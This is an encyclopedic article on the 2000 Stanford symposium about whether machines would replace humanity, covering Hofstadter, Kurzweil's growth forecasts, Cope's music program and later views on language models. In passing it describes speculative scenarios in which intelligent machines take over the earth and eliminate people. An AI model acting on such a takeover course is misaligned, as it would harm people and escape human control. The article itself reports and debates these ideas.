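# "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?": The Stanford Symposium of April 2000

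## The event, the speakers and the question they were asked

"Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" was a public symposium at Stanford University on the afternoon of Saturday 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist from Indiana University, organised and moderated it. Eight other people spoke: Ray Kurzweil, Bill Joy, Hans Moravec, John Holland, Kevin Kelly, Frank Drake, Ralph Merkle and John Koza. They discussed whether machines would overtake humans within the century and, if so, what people should do about it.

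The word "spiritual" in the title comes from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He used "spiritual machine" to mean one that has, or convincingly claims to have, inner experience and emotion as well as intelligence. In the book, being conscious is enough to count as spiritual, so a computer that claims to be conscious is also claiming to be spiritual. Religion is a small part of the idea, although Kurzweil did expect some machines to meditate and pray.

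Three days before the symposium, Engelbart (2000) forwarded the organisers' announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. According to the announcement, entry was free and the programme ran from 1 pm to 5.30 pm in room 200 of the Teaching Center in Stanford's Science and Engineering Quad. The audience could join in during the final third, from about 4 pm. Seven Stanford bodies sponsored the event: the Symbolic Systems Program, the Center for the Study of Language and Information, the departments of computer science and philosophy, the Center for Computer-Assisted Research in the Humanities, Channel 51 and the business school's Futurist Club.

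### The nine participants, in speaking order

Hofstadter opened the symposium. He was best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which won the Pulitzer Prize in 1980. According to a Stanford News article from February 2000, he earned his mathematics degree at Stanford in 1965, and his father, the Nobel physicist Robert Hofstadter, served on the faculty there for forty years.

Kurzweil, who came next, was an inventor whose products included a reading machine for the blind and electronic keyboards. Joy, who followed him, was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and the author of *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. The announcement credits him with founding Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. This appears to be a mistake, because Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* names Raj Reddy as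 the founder. A shorter announcement, which Zero Powers (2000) posted on 27 March in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, more safely describes him as "a pioneer of mobile robot research". Holland, a professor of computer science and psychology at the University of Michigan, invented the genetic algorithm, a method of solving problems by varying and recombining candidate solutions and selecting among them by score.

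The programme listed the other four as panel members. Kelly was an editor at the technology magazine *Wired* and had written *Out of Control*, a book about hybrids of biology and technology. Drake, a radio astronomer, headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Merkle was a computer scientist who had become a leading figure in nanotechnology. Koza invented genetic programming, which extends Holland's method to evolve computer programs or designs.

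The announcement lists four primary speakers and four panel members, but its closing paragraph refers to "three main speakers and five additional panelists". Perhaps the organisers moved Holland up from the panel after the text was written, but this is a guess.

Accounts of the speaking order conflict. Craig Kaplan, an attendee whose notes appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), puts Moravec before Holland. Another attendee, in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), dated four days after the event, puts Holland before Moravec. The transcript of Moravec's talk, organism.earth's *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, supports Kaplan's order. Moravec opens by remarking that "his closing comments" contradicted the previous speaker's claim to be in a minority, then turns to terrorists' use of new technologies, which was Joy's subject.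 He adds that Kurzweil has already covered most of what he had meant to say, and that he expects "the panel" to add further arguments. He doesn't mention Holland. So Moravec very probably spoke directly after Joy, and Holland after Moravec. The two accounts agree that Kurzweil and Joy spoke first, and Kelly, Drake, Merkle and Koza last.

### Two books and a magazine article

Kurzweil's and Moravec's books came out within a few months of each other. Both argued that computers were gaining power so quickly that machines would become vastly more intelligent than people some time in the next century. Gary Chapman wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* that this might leave human beings as something like pets, dependent on the machines' goodwill. Moravec called the future machines our "mind children" and suggested that humanity's main task was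 building its own successors. Kurzweil expected death to become avoidable by the middle of the century, as people moved their minds into computers.

Joy's article "Why the future doesn't need us" had just appeared in the April issue of *Wired*. In it he argued that some technologies were too dangerous to develop at all. Christine Peterson, the executive director of Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation to which Merkle belonged, sent her members the announcement, warned them that "things may get a bit heated" and asked them to keep the tone friendly. *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an attendee's account on Slashdot, lists Joy's article among the reasons the hall was full.

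### Moore's law, MIPS, uploading and nanotechnology

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do the computing, doubles about every two years. The speakers often used the name loosely for the growth of computing power per dollar. At that rate, the number grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and about 10^15 times, or a million billion, in a century. A popular version of the law, which appears in Kaplan's notes on Holland's talk, uses a doubling time of eighteen months, which makes the result after a century about a hundred thousand times larger still. The law describes past chips, and no law of physics guarantees that the doubling will continue.

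MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. A computer running at 1,000 MIPS carries out a billion steps each second. Moravec used the unit to compare computers with animal brains, and put 1,000 MIPS at roughly the level of a guppy, a small aquarium fish. Attendees' accounts are not always reliable on such numbers. The Ceptual Institute report, written by an attendee, gives 10 MIPS as the speed of computers at the time and 1,000 or more as the speed needed to mimic living things, but in the transcript Moravec says "now we have a thousand MIPS".

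Uploading means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. Moravec called this a "full download". In his book, Kurzweil distinguished two reasons for scanning a brain. One is to learn how brains work in general, so that researchers could build a machine on the same principles. The other is to record one particular brain in enough detail to preserve that person. Only the second is uploading, and Kurzweil thought it much harder because the copy would have to preserve far more detail.

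Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build materials and machines atom by atom, possibly using devices that copy themselves. Copying would make the products cheap, because the number of devices could double repeatedly without anyone having to build a factory for each one. It also frightened people, because a device that copied itself without limit would be very hard to stop.

### What the announcement asked

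The organisers began by summarising the two books. According to the organisers, Kurzweil and Moravec held that computing technology would outstrip people "intellectually and spiritually", becoming creative and emotional as well as clever, and would take over humanity's "self-appointed position" at the top of evolution. By this account, today's researchers were "striving, perhaps unwittingly, to render themselves obsolete", and the computers they used were helping them do it. In Engelbart's copy, the fields listed as contributing to this include artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, genetic algorithms and genetic programming. Merkle, Holland and Koza had each made their names in one of those fields, so the organisers were in effect asking them whether they were working towards their own replacement.

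The organisers then asked whether people would soon hand over to software minds living in virtual worlds that nobody could yet imagine. They asked whether moving whole minds onto the Web would become commonplace, and whether thinking would take place in silicon, millions of times faster than in living tissue. Would children alive then, or their children, be the last generation to know "the human condition"? The organisers also asked whether immortality would replace mortality, and whether separate personalities would blur and merge once minds no longer needed bodies.

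These questions don't all depend on each other. A machine could surpass every human thinker without anyone ever uploading a person, and uploading could work without personalities merging. "Replace" could also mean that machines kill people off, that they do everything people do and do it better, or that people turn into them. According to the Ceptual Institute attendee, Hofstadter phrased the question that day as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", with 2093 as one possible year. That wording leans towards the last meaning, since it leaves open whether the successors would count as us.

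The organisers clearly expected some readers to laugh. They conceded that the scenarios were "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking", and joked about the date ("take the date as you will"). But they insisted that the books were "not the works of crackpots", citing often very favourable reviews at the highest level of the national press. Those reviews were a fair reason to hold a public discussion, but they are weak evidence for the forecasts, since a good review mostly shows that a serious person found the book interesting. Kelly did not treat the event as an April Fools' joke, and later wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the question "was serious".

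### Was there an earlier gathering?

The Ceptual Institute attendee calls the Stanford meeting "the second in an impromptu sequence of such gatherings", without saying what the first was. The best candidate is a symposium at Indiana University on 6 March 1999, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?" Kambouris, Meister and Witmer (1999) passed its programme on to a discussion list in *millennarian dooms*. It lists Hofstadter as giving the welcome and introduction. The symposium dealt with the same wave of books as the Stanford meeting, and its reasoning was similar. The programme includes the question of why, if all this is "groundless poppycock", top publishers print it and leading newspapers review it.

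More than 300 people came to that meeting, according to Chapman in the Los Angeles Times. Nine Indiana academics made up the panel, which did not include Kurzweil or Moravec. Rob Kling, who studied the social side of computing, told Chapman that the two had avoided the economics of their predictions. He argued that the companies that build machines mostly want them for narrow jobs, such as a robotic arm for a factory, and that there was very little demand for general-purpose superintelligence. He added that most people's trouble was with computers that were too stupid. His argument applies however fast chips become, because even a powerful enough computer won't fulfill the forecasts unless somebody pays to turn it into a mind. Moravec's Stanford talk offers a sort of answer, a sequence of household and factory robots in which each generation is supposed to fund the next.

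The other possibility is a series that Hofstadter organised at Stanford in the autumn of 1997, while he was a visiting scholar at the Center for Computer-Assisted Research in the Humanities, one of the sponsors of the 2000 event. The Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* lists four meetings on whether computers were approaching human creativity, one each on chess and go, language and literature, musical composition, and puns and humour. Those would make the April 2000 event at least the fifth, unless the whole series counts as one gathering. The Indiana event fits "second" better, but Chapman names Kling as its organiser, and no participant or attendee seems to have identified the first gathering, so the link remains an inference.

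### Two debates in one afternoon

Mike Linksvayer, who was in the audience, thought the speakers were having two arguments at once. He described both in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (Linksvayer, 2000), a post to the extropians mailing list, whose members were enthusiastic about using technology to go beyond human limits.

Kurzweil and Moravec expected machine intelligence to reach or exceed the human level quickly, while Holland and Koza expected this to happen slowly. Linksvayer put "intelligence" in quotation marks because its meaning was vague and the speakers didn't discuss it. Without a shared definition, people can predict different dates simply because they have different machines in mind.

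The other argument was about relinquishment, Joy's proposal to give up developing certain technologies because the knowledge itself is too dangerous. Linksvayer put Joy on one side, supported by Koza, and Merkle and Moravec on the other, supported by Kurzweil. He did not place Kelly or Drake in either debate. The Slashdot summary supports the general division. Its author also found that the speakers differed mainly over the time frame and over how much danger self-copying machines posed. Koza's support for Joy is less certain, because neither that summary nor the published excerpts from Kaplan's notes mention it. Both describe him talking about computing power.

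The sides in the first debate don't exactly match those in the second. Joy agreed with the optimists that computers and nanomachinery would keep advancing, and according to the Slashdot author, this belief led him to his warning. Koza could consistently have sided with Joy while expecting intelligent machines to take a long time, because an engineered disease or a self-copying nanomachine doesn't need to think in order to kill people.

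## Hofstadter's unease and how he chose the panel

According to the Ceptual Institute attendee, Hofstadter began by saying that he had organised the meeting for selfish reasons and not to educate the audience. He hoped somebody would give him an idea that made sense of science's discoveries and human experience together. The attendee and Craig Kaplan both wrote down parts of the opening, mostly in their own words.

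Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, later gave a simpler motive, which was that Kurzweil's writing had worried him. He didn't expect the forecasts to come true, but he thought they might, and he kept saying he didn't want that to happen in his children's lifetime. Mitchell recalled that he organised two conferences on the subject. David Chalmers, another former student, listed them as Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000, which supports the guess that the Indiana meeting was the first in the "sequence" the attendee mentioned.

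### Who will be "we"?

Hofstadter's question to the audience, "Who will be 'we' in '93?", came from an essay he had written about seven years earlier. He told the science writer John Horgan that he first called the essay "Who will be we, in 2493?" and changed the year to 2093 a few years later (*Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, 2025). The attendee's report gives both years, so Hofstadter may well have mentioned both at Stanford.

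In the essay he asked whether "mindchildren", Moravec's word for our machine successors, would count as "us" in the same way as our great-great-grandchildren will. A great-great-grandchild carries on average a sixteenth of your genes, and you will probably never meet, yet hardly anybody thinks of great-great-grandchildren as replacing humanity. If they count as "us" because they inherit our language, knowledge and culture, a machine could inherit those too. But great-great-grandchildren will also have human bodies and, presumably, the same kind of inner life as ours, and a machine might have neither. The answer depends on which of these things you think matters, and on whether a machine can have an inner life at all.

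The attendee also describes two cartoons. In one, a fish tells another that life out of water is a crazy idea because nothing could breathe there, while a frog hops onto land nearby going "ribbit, ribbit". In the other, a scientist tells a colleague that a thinking device is a crazy idea, while an automaton from 2150 goes "robot, robot".

The cartoons are a fair argument against ruling something out just because you can't picture how it would work. But they aren't evidence that thinking machines will come, since one could draw a similar cartoon about any idea that later failed. Land animals also never replaced fish, so even if the analogy holds, it supports new kinds of mind appearing alongside ours, not ours disappearing.

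### How Cope's program made music

According to Kaplan's notes, Hofstadter said that AI had made great strides. He gave the example of a program by the composer David Cope whose music listeners had taken for human work.

This example was painful for him. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he had predicted that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat everyone at chess. He had been even more confident about music, mocking the idea that a cheap, mass-produced box could turn out new Chopin or Bach as a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In announcing a debate between the two men, UC Santa Cruz (1996), where Cope taught, summarized Hofstadter's view that a program would need full human intelligence and even consciousness to compose deep and original music or become world chess champion.

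Computers mastered chess first. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. By then Hofstadter had already encountered Cope's program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI (pronounced "Emmy"). Cope had started work on it in 1981 and had it running by 1987.

EMI's basic method, as Hofstadter explained in *Sounds Like Bach*, was to chop up a composer's pieces and reassemble the fragments into a new one. Cope called this "recombinant music". Two constraints kept the result from being a jumble:

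- Each voice (each separate melodic line) had to flow from note to note much as the voices did in the source pieces, so that one fragment led smoothly into the next.
- Each fragment had to occupy a similar position in the new piece to the one it had occupied in the old, so that, for instance, material from an ending would tend to come near the end.

Hofstadter compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges of neighbouring pieces have to fit and the picture also has to make sense. He thought neither constraint would achieve much alone. The real program had many more mechanisms for picking up a composer's style, but nobody gave it a theory of what music expresses, or any experiences to express.

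### What the listeners heard

In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter found a mazurka, a Polish dance, in Cope's book *Computers and Musical Style*. EMI had composed it in the style of Chopin. He played it several times at his piano. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he recalled that he knew all fifty or sixty of Chopin's mazurkas very well and felt sure nobody could fool him. The piece was slightly nostalgic and didn't seem to copy any particular work. He noticed a few glitches and might not have believed it was a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. He telephoned Cope to ask how the program worked.

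EMI's music shook Hofstadter. He admitted that if he had only read about the program's design, he would have paid it little or no attention, because its principles didn't seem very new or promising.

He then lectured about EMI around the United States and Canada, and tested his audiences. They heard a few short two-voice pieces, at least one by Bach and at least one by EMI, and voted on which was which. Usually about two-thirds voted correctly. The people who got it wrong were not always the least musical.

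In the simplest case, a choice between one piece by Bach and one by EMI, guessing would get half the votes right, so two-thirds is better than chance. Suppose that some listeners can hear the difference and the rest guess. If a third can hear it, they all vote correctly, and so do half of the others, which makes two-thirds in total. On that assumption, most of the audience couldn't tell Bach from EMI, but enough could to show that EMI's imitations, though good, were distinguishable from the originals.

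The result people remembered came from a lecture at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, which Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?* dates to 1999. The audience heard one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. According to Hofstadter, nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty thought the EMI piece was by Chopin and the Chopin piece was by the computer. Kala Pierson, a student who had made the same mistake, wrote to him about the "collective gasp" when he announced the answer and the "delighted horror" that followed.

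The vote covered only one pair of pieces on one occasion. Anyone who relied on a mistaken idea of what Chopin would do got both pieces wrong, so the vote doesn't show how often EMI would fool the same people over twenty pairs. It does show that expert musicians could mistake EMI's music for Chopin's, which Hofstadter had once thought absurd.

### Why a simple method frightened him

Unlike many people who dislike the idea of machine creativity, Hofstadter had long been convinced that people are machines of a kind. In his longer essay about EMI, "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye – And Doing My Best Not to Flinch", he said he could imagine ideas, emotions and awareness arising from electronic circuits as easily as from proteins. Deep Blue's victory hadn't upset him much. He learned from it that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, just as people had learned from earlier computers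 that arithmetic was.

He thought that machines would reach full human intelligence only when they were as complex as a brain and had the same overall kind of mental architecture. EMI didn't have full human intelligence, but it seemed to him to do one of the deepest things that humans do, and it did so by cutting and pasting.

In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter listed three possible conclusions that depressed him: Chopin, music or the human mind might be much shallower than he had thought. If EMI could go on producing pieces that moved him as Chopin's did, he could no longer trust his feelings on hearing Chopin as evidence of what was in Chopin's heart, and would have to consider that Chopin had been only a very fluent craftsman. The conclusion about the mind was the worst. It would mean that a few chips could bypass the brain's 100 billion neurons and roughly ten quadrillion connections,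 and that a program that had never loved, suffered or feared death could produce art as powerful as any.

A good reply is that EMI started from Chopin's own music. Whatever feeling a listener hears in the new mazurka may have come through the fragments and habits that EMI took from the old ones. Recombining material is much easier than inventing it, so EMI's ability to extend a style doesn't show that the style was easy to create. Hofstadter suggested something similar in the abstract for a talk, *Musical Pattern Versus Musical Meaning*, where he wrote that musical meaning seems to come largely from the emotions of the person who first conceived the notes.

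He might have answered that the reply doesn't remove the whole problem, and he would have been right. Chopin also learned from earlier composers.

 

Every composer recombines to some extent, so the line between recombining and inventing isn't sharp. Still, a listener's sense of meeting another soul in the music is not reliable evidence that a soul put it there. Hofstadter was surprised at how few people in his audiences seemed bothered by this.

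### The "High IQ" and "Low IQ" routes

According to Kaplan's notes, Hofstadter also described two ways technology might destroy the planet. On the "High IQ" route, intelligent machines take over the earth and perhaps eliminate the human race. On the "Low IQ" route, tiny machines copy themselves uncontrollably and turn everything into grey goo. This second danger was one of Joy's reasons for wanting restraint.

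Grey goo requires a machine that can copy itself from the materials around it, but the machine could be no more intelligent than mould. A takeover by intelligent machines requires somebody to solve the problem of intelligence first. A successful argument that machine intelligence is centuries away would therefore be a reason to worry less about a takeover, but not about grey goo.

Cope's program, EMI, doesn't belong on either route, because nobody dies. Hofstadter feared that it would show people they were less remarkable than they had believed. That fear doesn't depend on machines becoming hostile, or even very powerful.

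### Who was missing from the panel

Hofstadter told the audience that he had, in the attendee's phrase, "stacked the day's deck", but people who were there disagreed about how. Ken Clements wrote to the extropians mailing list that Hofstadter had admitted to inviting nobody from the anti-technology movement, which left Joy as the only person on that side. Linksvayer replied that Hofstadter had instead left out people who believe that intelligence requires a biological brain, and that Joy, despite his fears, didn't seem to be one of them.

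Linksvayer's version is probably right. The Slashdot summary reported that nobody on the panel doubted that intelligent machines would eventually be possible, and that Hofstadter admitted this was partly because he had invited no serious naysayers. The Ceptual Institute attendee also understood that the day was not meant for debating whether an AI could be conscious. Clements may have heard that there were no naysayers and assumed that "naysayers" meant opponents of technology.

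Hofstadter could have found such naysayers across the bay from Stanford at Berkeley, where John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, two of the best-known philosophical critics of AI, both taught. Searle asked people to imagine a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a book of rules to answer Chinese messages. His answers look fluent to people outside, but he understands neither the messages nor his answers. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on having a body and on background know-how that nobody can write down as rules. In England, the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can see truths that no program could prove.

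Hofstadter had little patience with this camp. He later said that Searle and Dreyfus had failed to understand that a brain is matter obeying physical law, and that a computer could in principle simulate it. Searle's answer was that a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet, so a simulated brain may not understand anything. The disagreement is over whether thinking is more like a storm or more like arithmetic, where simulating a sum produces a real sum.

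There was a sensible case for keeping all this out. Searle had published his Chinese room argument in 1980, and twenty years of debate had not moved either side much. If he had been on stage, the panel might easily have spent the afternoon on it. His absence let the speakers take the possibility of intelligent machines as given and argue about how soon they would come, what was missing from the software and whether anyone should try to stop them. Much of that doesn't depend on consciousness, because a machine that feels nothing can still take your job or release a plague.

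But Hofstadter's own question does depend on it. Suppose that machines eventually do everything that people do, and that people die out. One can at least argue that "we" have continued in another form if the machines have inner lives, but if Searle is right and they have none, then nobody is left, however impressive the machines' behaviour. Because Hofstadter left out the people who would have pressed this point, the panel could more easily discuss whether machines would be our heirs, but it was less likely to find out whether that was possible. Slashdot's *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, a notice posted before the event, had already asked whether it wasn't more fundamental to settle if computers could be conscious.

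Hofstadter picked the eight panelists partly because they accepted that machines will one day think, so their agreement on this is very weak evidence that it's true, even though they were well informed. Their large disagreements are more informative, because he hadn't arranged those.

One reader of the Slashdot summary complained about a different gap. The reader wrote that many scientists in fields such as neural networks and machine learning had chosen their careers because they expected Moore's law to let them build intelligent machines in their lifetime, and that Hofstadter should have asked them instead of people who wrote popular books. The criticism was unfair to Moravec, Holland and Koza, who had all built things. But none of the speakers was known chiefly for neural networks, which eventually changed Hofstadter's mind.

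### "Nothing new"

As the crowd thinned, the Ceptual Institute attendee asked Hofstadter whether he had found what he was looking for. He said no. In the attendee's paraphrase, he had heard nothing new that day that pointed towards the theory he wanted, though he was still hopeful. His complaint was only about that theory, and he was not saying that the talks were worthless. A few days later he sent the attendee a short note of thanks for the report, so he had apparently seen this account, and he didn't publicly object to it.

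His disappointment is not very surprising. Several speakers had already published their main ideas, and he had excluded the people most likely to attack the assumption all the speakers shared.

### Doubts about Kurzweil

Hofstadter returned to the subject in "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", an essay for a 2005 volume honouring Holland. The title refers to both faster chips, the basis of Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts, and the evolutionary methods that Holland and Koza had developed. In 2010, Chalmers named the essay as one of the few academic discussions of superintelligent machines.

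In May 2006 Hofstadter returned to Stanford for the first Singularity Summit, a conference on the idea that self-improving AI would cause a sudden and radical break in human history. He doubted that this would happen in the foreseeable future.

Hofstadter also didn't want Kurzweil's ideas to come true. *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"* (Cohen, 2008) is a conversation from September 2007 in which he discussed them. According to excerpts in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that a world with AI would be "too alien" for him and that he preferred computers to stay "very very stupid". He thought that Kurzweil's ideas, if they came true, would certainly "spell the end of human life".

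In private, Hofstadter was already frightened during these years. In May 2014 he spoke to about twenty Google engineers, and Mitchell, who was there, wrote down how he began: "I am terrified. Terrified." He told them about EMI and the vote at Eastman. Afterwards he told Mitchell that he was still very sceptical of Kurzweil's scenarios, but that perhaps only the timescale was wrong, and computers might overtake people while everyone believed that nothing was happening. The engineers seemed puzzled. Mitchell came to think that they and Hofstadter were worried about different things. He feared discovering that intelligence and creativity were a "bag of tricks" more than he feared a machine that was too clever or malicious.

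### What changed in 2023

By 2023 the skepticism had gone. Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, could now hold conversations and solve problems. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes an interview from that year in which Hofstadter called the collapse of some of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience" and compared it to watching a tsunami approach. He thought it conceivable, but not certain, that AI would destroy humanity. If it didn't, it might still make humanity a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent, which people would understand no better than cockroaches understand us.

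Hofstadter gave his reasons to David Brooks of the *New York Times* the same summer. He had long held that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complicated situation, mostly by analogy. For example, if you tell me that you didn't read my article and I answer that I never wanted you to, you recognise "sour grapes" at once and ignore nearly everything else about the scene. He said that AI now did this all the time, though two years earlier it could not do it reliably. If a machine can do this in ways that make sense, he saw no good reason to deny that it thinks. He also believed that consciousness goes along with thinking and comes in degrees, from a bee to a dog to an adult human, so he concluded that people would soon have to accept that these machines are conscious to some degree.

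Brooks objected that the machines depended on human thought. They rearranged sentences that people had written after real experiences of love, failure and loss, and had no such experiences of their own. One can make the same objection to EMI, which drew on Chopin's music rather than text from the internet. The objection is weaker against a language model, because it can deal with situations far removed from any particular text it learned from, whereas EMI only had to sound like its sources. But it is still a good objection to inferring consciousness from thinking, because a machine that learned from human descriptions of feeling would write convincingly about feeling whether or not it had any. Brooks said that he still held his view after their conversation, though a lot less fervently.

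The models also fit awkwardly with Hofstadter's theory of the self. He believed that an "I" comes from a "strange loop", feedback in which a system represents itself and the representation changes it. In a typical language model, signals pass through the network in one direction to produce each word. A commenter under the transcript pointed out that there is still some looping, because the model takes in its own earlier words before producing the next one, much as a person might jot down thoughts and reread them. The commenter was still surprised that such a limited loop could work so well.

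The language models only partly confirmed what Hofstadter had feared since hearing EMI. Their basic design is much simpler than a brain's, which he had not expected. But companies train the largest ones on many thousands of chips, not the "handful of state-of-the-art chips" he had imagined in *Sounds Like Bach*, and use a large share of everything that people have ever written. One could take the need for so much computing power and text as a sign that the human mind is deep after all.

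Hofstadter took no such comfort. When Horgan asked him in June 2025 whether ChatGPT still scared him, he said that it did, as did all of today's AI. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator because it's fun. He now thought a singularity "very possible", and that people might end up like cockroaches or amoebas beside successors they had designed. He also wondered whether to rename his old essay again, as "Who will be we, in 2033?" That would move the year in the title from five centuries away, when he wrote the essay, to eight years away. He told Horgan in the same answer that he couldn't give a time frame, so the new date is better read as a sign of his alarm than as a forecast.

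## Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil's talk supplied the forecast that the other speakers argued about. Attendees' notes preserve its outline, and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the full reasoning nine months later. The argument runs like this:

1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for a century, through five technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.
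2. Whenever one technology neared its limits, another took over, and this will keep happening.
3. A $1,000 computer will therefore match the processing power of a human brain by about 2020.
4. Scanning and reverse-engineering the brain will supply the software.
5. Machines with that hardware and software will be intelligent, and also "spiritual".

Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on his claim about brain scanning. A faster computer running the same program gives the same answers sooner, and Kurzweil agreed that brain-sized hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was more controversial.

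### Why a new technology should always turn up

Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

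Kurzweil thought that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. The century-long trend consists of several such curves, each taking over from the last. At Stanford, according to Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's collection, he gave the example of transistors, which replaced vacuum tubes just when tubes seemed to have reached their limit. He expected flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

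The law of accelerating returns is his explanation of why the growth continues. Better computers help engineers to design still better ones. Kurzweil turned this into a small model, in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

- V = aW (computing power is proportional to knowledge)
- dW/dt = bV (knowledge grows in proportion to computing power)

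Together these give dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computers also grows exponentially. This makes the growth rate itself rise, which he called "double exponential" growth.

Kurzweil's exponential result depends on the first equation, which makes computing power proportional to knowledge. If the easy improvements come first, so that computing power grows only as the square root of knowledge, its growth over time is linear. Kurzweil considered his assumption conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects, and it fits the century he plotted. But four changes of technology are a small sample, and not every technology has found a successor in time. Airliners got much faster when jets replaced propellers but have cruised at about the same speed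 for sixty years, which counts against a law that Kurzweil applied to "all of technology".

Kurzweil also answered critics who said that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. He wrote that technology draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, and that neither is likely to run short soon. However, his double exponential also depends on growing spending on computers, which can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. Once that spending levels off, his own equations give only ordinary exponential growth.

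### Twenty million billion calculations a second

To say when computers would catch up with the brain, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. The estimate behind the forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has three factors:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

This estimate of 20 million billion assumes that the connections between neurons do nearly all the computing and all work at once. Each connection is about ten million times slower than an electronic circuit, so the brain gets its power from having a hundred trillion of them.

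The estimate is rough. In a self-interview for the "About the Author" section of a later book, *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil put the figure at about 10^14, with 10^16 as the cautious end of the range. Koza's brain-second, at 10^15 operations, makes the brain twenty times slower than the 1999 figure. But such errors hardly matter under exponential growth. If computing power doubles annually, it grows by a factor of twenty in a little over four years and by a factor of a thousand in about ten.

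An error in the growth rate matters much more. According to Kaplan's notes, Kurzweil told the audience that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would be at least as powerful as all the human brains on earth combined. He rounded the population up to ten billion, which makes the target 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. Going from one brain in 2020 to ten billion in 2050 takes about 33 doublings in 30 years, or one every eleven months. If power per dollar doubled every eighteen months instead, a $1,000 computer would reach the target in 2070, and if it doubled every two years, in 2086.

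Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, is therefore too slow by itself. Kurzweil accounted for the difference by pointing out that smaller circuits also run faster, because electrons travel a shorter distance. A chip with twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, does four times as much work, which is two doublings in two years.

The 2050 date agrees with the book, where he predicted that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one brain by about 2020 and of a thousand brains by 2029. That is ten doublings in nine years, again about one every eleven months. At that pace, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains in 2050. His later dates varied slightly. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, gives the mid-2040s. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave 2055 and added that he might be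 "off by a year or two".

Much of the forecast also depends on the growth speeding up. Kurzweil fitted a curve to his 49 machines in which computing power per dollar doubles about every fourteen and a half months in 2000 and every eight months by 2050. If the rate had stayed at its 2000 level on the curve, a $1,000 computer would match one human brain in about 2028 instead of 2023, the date he got from the curve. It would match all human brains in about 2068 instead of 2049.

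Kurzweil's hardware forecast has held up well so far, at least by his own count. In a talk in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said the computing a dollar buys had increased 75 quadrillion times since 1939. That is 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months on average. His fitted curve gives about fourteen times more growth over the same period, so the real machines were only three or four years behind it. The comparison is loose, because an AI chip doing simple arithmetic in bulk is not much like a 1939 calculator, but few forecasts made in 2001 have held up as well.

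### Getting the software out of a brain

Kurzweil described several ways to get the data needed to reverse-engineer the brain. Researchers could freeze a brain and examine it in very thin slices, recording every neuron and connection. They could scan living brains from outside with improved MRI machines. Or they could send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record everything from close up, which he expected to be possible by 2030. Moravec told the Stanford audience that reverse-engineering the brain was Kurzweil's "favorite scenario" and not his own, according to organism.earth's transcript.

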